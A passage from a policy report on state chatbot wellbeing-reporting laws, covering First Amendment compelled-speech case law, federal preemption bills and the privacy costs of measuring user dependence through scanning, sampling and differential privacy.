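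A chatbot law could similarly bar people who sue a company from using its required dependence figure as evidence of liability, but still let them use its internal emails and research. The protection would lapse if the company misreported the figure. But this would make a lawsuit harder for a family whose best evidence was that the company knew how common dependence was. It might not make companies much more candid either, because employees would still worry about what they wrote to each other while preparing the report.

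Protecting the emails and research as well would probably make employees more candid, but a company could then hide damaging findings by attaching them to its yearly report. Legislators who want to try legal protection should start by protecting only the figure.

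## What free-speech and privacy law allow

The best defences against gaming the metrics require a regulator to define them and companies to publish the results. In the United States, companies can challenge such a rule as compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

A court first decides what kind of speech the law compels, and that largely determines how hard the law will be to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes three tests:

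| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a sufficient government interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
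| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. His advert didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his service.

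Courts disagree about how far this test applies beyond adverts. Minnesota's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), which defends a warning label for social media, cites rulings that treated calorie counts on menus, country-of-origin labels on meat and a gun-safety pamphlet as commercial speech. Customers see all three when deciding what to buy. A wellbeing metric on an app store page would fit that pattern better than the same metric in a state database.

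### When a required fact becomes an opinion

An accurate statement can still fail the lenient test if the government dictates its wording. In 2012 the SEC required companies using certain minerals from the Congo region to investigate whether the trade had financed armed groups. Companies that couldn't rule it out had to state, in a public report and on their websites, that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free".

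A federal appeals court in Washington, DC struck down the required statement in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, in 2014 and again in 2015. The judges in the majority thought the phrase made companies accept moral blame for a war. They didn't accept that the government's precise definition made the phrase a plain statement of fact. They reasoned that otherwise officials could define "fair trade" and force companies to announce that their goods didn't meet the definition. The court left the duty to investigate and report in place, and suggested that the SEC could use the reports to compile its own list of products.

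A chatbot company could make the same objection to announcing that 4% of its users were "emotionally dependent" under a state's definition. It would have a weaker case if it had to report that 4% of surveyed users said they would be distressed to lose access.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year. The reports had to cover, among other things, whether and how the companies defined six categories of content, including hate speech and disinformation. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but admitted that the reports didn't easily fit the usual definition of commercial speech because they weren't adverts and companies had no particular economic motive to provide them.

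The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in September 2024 (*X Corp. v. Bonta*, 2024). It held that the reports on content categories weren't commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the court's view that the reports would make each company reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues". The court also blocked the required counts of posts flagged in those categories, so a requirement to report contested judgements may still be blocked even if companies report them as numbers. California settled in February 2025 and paid $345,576 for X's legal costs, according to AEI, a think tank critical of the law.

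The Ninth Circuit had also blocked a California law requiring companies to report on whether their online products could expose children to harmful content. The court objected that companies had to "opine" on harm from other people's speech, unlike laws that require them to collect and disclose purely factual information. That distinction helps anyone defending a requirement to report the number of crisis referrals, but it is less helpful to SB 1119, which makes companies assess the risk of emotional harm to children. California could reply that a chatbot's messages come from the company's own product, whereas the earlier case involved posts by third parties.

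### Rulings since 2025

New York has done better with similar laws. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York considered a duty to disclose policies on hateful conduct. It reasoned that whether a company has such policies is uncontroversial, even if their content might be controversial. The state could therefore require disclosure under the lenient test if companies didn't have to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. New York's highest court later confirmed that the law didn't require companies to refer to that definition.

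In August 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to another New York law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires platforms to disclose how they deal with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. He ruled that companies only had "to speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). The same wellbeing reporting requirement might therefore be upheld in New York but struck down in California. Oregon and Washington, the other two states that rely on referral counts, are also in the Ninth Circuit.

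The closest case about AI is a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI over a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge also cautioned that xAI could well win in the end, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

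On appeal, xAI wants the court to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. A July brief in the appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech is broader than that and includes the training-data summaries. If the court accepts xAI's reading, even a plain count of crisis referrals could face a stricter test, because a company that files one isn't advertising or selling anything.

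The trade group NetChoice sued in June 2025 over Minnesota's law requiring platforms to disclose usage percentiles. The state agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until the court ruled on an injunction, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law*, and the court appears not to have ruled yet. NetChoice's main free-speech argument is that platforms' algorithms are like a newspaper's editorial decisions. That is a serious objection to the parts of the law about ranking content, but a platform that reports the 99th percentile of time spent reveals no editorial opinion.

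NetChoice also complains on its case page (2025) that the law exposes trade secrets and demands data from around the world. These two complaints apply more directly to the percentiles. A chatbot law could reduce the second problem by covering only users in the state.

States have had more trouble with health warnings. In November 2025 a judge blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell minors about social media's effects on their health and developing brains (Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). He applied strict scrutiny and pointed out that Colorado could give minors the information itself. A federal appeals court blocked Texas's health warnings on pornography sites. It accepted that the warnings were commercial speech but found them controversial because experts disagreed about the science.

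*Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (Hoggard, 2026) reports that the state's law was on hold by July 2026. The state argues that signing in to a platform is a commercial transaction because users give the company data and attention for advertisers in exchange for access. Even if that argument succeeds, the state must still show that its warning is factual and uncontroversial. A law on wellbeing metrics can avoid much of this dispute by requiring companies to report the numbers but not to blame their chatbots for them.

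### Which duties are most exposed

Courts don't appear to have ruled on any of the chatbot reporting duties. NetChoice could bring a challenge, since its members include OpenAI, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The rulings on other products suggest this order, from the safest duty to the most exposed:

| Duty | Legal exposure | Main weakness | How to reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count of crisis referrals | Low | The report isn't an advert or part of a sale | Let companies add an explanation |
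| Usage percentile | Low to moderate | Trade secrets and the cost of compiling data | Cover a few measures, for users in the state |
| Dependence rate on a prescribed definition | Moderate to high | The definition is contested | Report the answers to specific questions, without the label |
| Company's opinion of its product's harm | High | It resembles the reports the Ninth Circuit blocked | Require test results instead |

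The legally safest reporting duty is also one of the least informative. Legislators who want to measure dependence instead could use the approach the appeals court suggested to the SEC. Companies would report how many users said they had lost sleep or stopped seeing friends, and the state would decide whether to call that dependence.

Courts can also reject a duty to report facts because it is too burdensome. Another appeals court thought Florida went too far when it required platforms to explain each decision to remove a post, because they remove millions of posts a day. Reporting a yearly total would be much less work than explaining every flagged conversation. In Arkansas, a judge objected to a dashboard for parents because platforms would have had to collect age information from every visitor and identify every child. A duty to report separately on teenagers could fail for the same reason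 unless companies could use the age estimates they already have.

Keeping reports confidential gives a reporting law only limited protection from a First Amendment challenge. Courts blocked California's requirement for reports on children even though the reports were confidential, and the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment could still apply to speech that only the government reads. With confidential reports, companies can't object that they have to broadcast the state's message to their customers. But confidentiality also weakens the state's claim to the lenient test, which courts have justified mostly by consumers' interest in being informed.

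The state would have to justify the requirement by its own need for the data, a familiar argument because companies already report workplace injuries and drug side effects to regulators. Keeping the reports confidential would probably help most in defending a requirement to report a dependence rate, since a regulator could try several definitions without making a company endorse any of them in public. It would do little to help defend a requirement that companies give an opinion about harm.

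### Federal laws that could displace state duties

Congress can override state reporting duties, and the extent depends on a few words in each bill. The Congressional Research Service compares three bills on online platforms:

| Bill | State laws it would displace |
| --- | --- |
| KIDS Act | Those that conflict with it; states could still give minors greater protection |
| Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act | Those that "cover" the same requirements |
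| House version of the Kids Online Safety Act | Those that "relate to" its provisions |

If a federal law required parental controls and a state required companies to report how many teenagers lost sleep, the state's requirement would probably stand under the KIDS Act's wording, because a company could comply with both. It would probably also survive the "cover" wording unless the federal law dealt with reporting. Under the "relate to" wording, which courts read very broadly, a company could argue that the state's requirement is void because both laws concern children's safety online.

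The House has passed the KIDS Act, but none of the three bills had become law by late August 2026. Any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order meant to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Oregon, Washington and Colorado passed chatbot laws in 2026.

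Section 230, an older federal law, overrides state laws that would hold online services liable for publishing other people's content. It is unlikely to block wellbeing reporting requirements, because requiring a company to count referrals doesn't make it liable for what anyone wrote.

### The privacy cost of counting

A reporting duty that survives in court can still harm the people it is meant to protect, because software has to read what users typed and infer their state of mind to count those with suicidal thoughts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that SB 243's crisis protocols could lead companies to keep chat logs and process sensitive mental health information, against users' wishes and possibly against other privacy laws.

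Stored labels can also cause harm after they have served their purpose. A spouse in a custody dispute might seek a company's record that labels the mother "emotionally dependent," or a hacker might publish it. Users who know about the scanning may stop confiding in the chatbot. The reported rate of suicidal thoughts would then fall because users were hiding them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, including mental health. The EU's highest court has held that this kind of protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A flag for suicidal planning would almost certainly qualify for this protection. Whether a flag for emotional reliance would qualify is less clear, since calling a chatbot a best friend isn't a symptom of an illness.

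Companies can process health data in the EU only under specific exceptions, such as the user's explicit consent. Other exceptions depend on EU law or a member state's law, which can permit processing for a substantial public interest, public health or statistics, with safeguards. A Californian reporting law wouldn't meet this requirement, so a company might be able to scan conversations in California but not in the EU. When Facebook began using AI to look for suicidal posts around the world in 2017, it left out the EU because of privacy law. An EU mandate for wellbeing metrics should therefore state what companies may infer about users, for what purpose, and when they must delete those inferences.

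Winters and colleagues' People-First bill limits emotional profiling but exempts the processing of chat logs for user safety or to comply with the bill. Without these exemptions, companies would struggle to produce the dependence metrics it requires.

The exemption has two gaps if courts read it literally. It mentions only chat logs, although the bill's definition of emotional dependence also refers to patterns of use, such as logging in every night. The limits on using emotional labels also apply only to labels created through emotional profiling. Since safety processing doesn't count as profiling, a company might label a user as dependent for its quarterly report, then use the label to decide which discount would stop her from cancelling. Legislators could close both gaps by exempting usage data too and banning the use of safety labels for any other purpose.

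Companies can avoid classifying most users by sampling. To estimate a rate of 0.15% to within a tenth of its value, a company with a very large user base needs a random sample of about 256,000 users. For ChatGPT, that is roughly one weekly user in 4,700. A companion app with 300,000 users could use a smaller sample, but it would still have to include nearly half of them. Sampling can't replace the scanning needed for crisis referrals, because a company has to detect a person in crisis before it can send them a helpline number.

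Publishing only totals protects users' privacy from readers of the report, but not from the company, which still has to label individuals to calculate the totals. Small totals can also identify people. If a report showed that one 14-year-old in a thinly populated county was dependent on AI, her classmates might guess who she was.

A company can hide any one person's contribution by adding a random number to each total, a method called differential privacy. At one strict setting, the random number has a standard deviation of about 14. That makes no practical difference to a count of 300,000, but it could easily turn 30 into 16 or 44.

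Deleting the labels after counting would reduce the risk of leaks but leave auditors with little to check. As a compromise, companies could keep a small random sample, without names, for a fixed period and let only the auditor open it. People could still be identified from the sample, because they mention their employers, towns and children when they talk about their problems.

Opt-in surveys let companies measure wellbeing without covertly inferring it, and explicit consent can satisfy the GDPR. But these surveys don't measure the wellbeing of people who decline. If 30% of users take part and 2% of those participants are dependent, the rate among all users could be anywhere from 0.6% to 70.6% when nothing is known about the rest. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires assumptions about the people who declined.

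Consent is even harder to get for children. The People-First bill requires a parent's permission to process a child's chat logs, with an age limit of 13 or 18 depending on the state. A survey with the same rule would miss teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, including some who may use it to talk about trouble at home.
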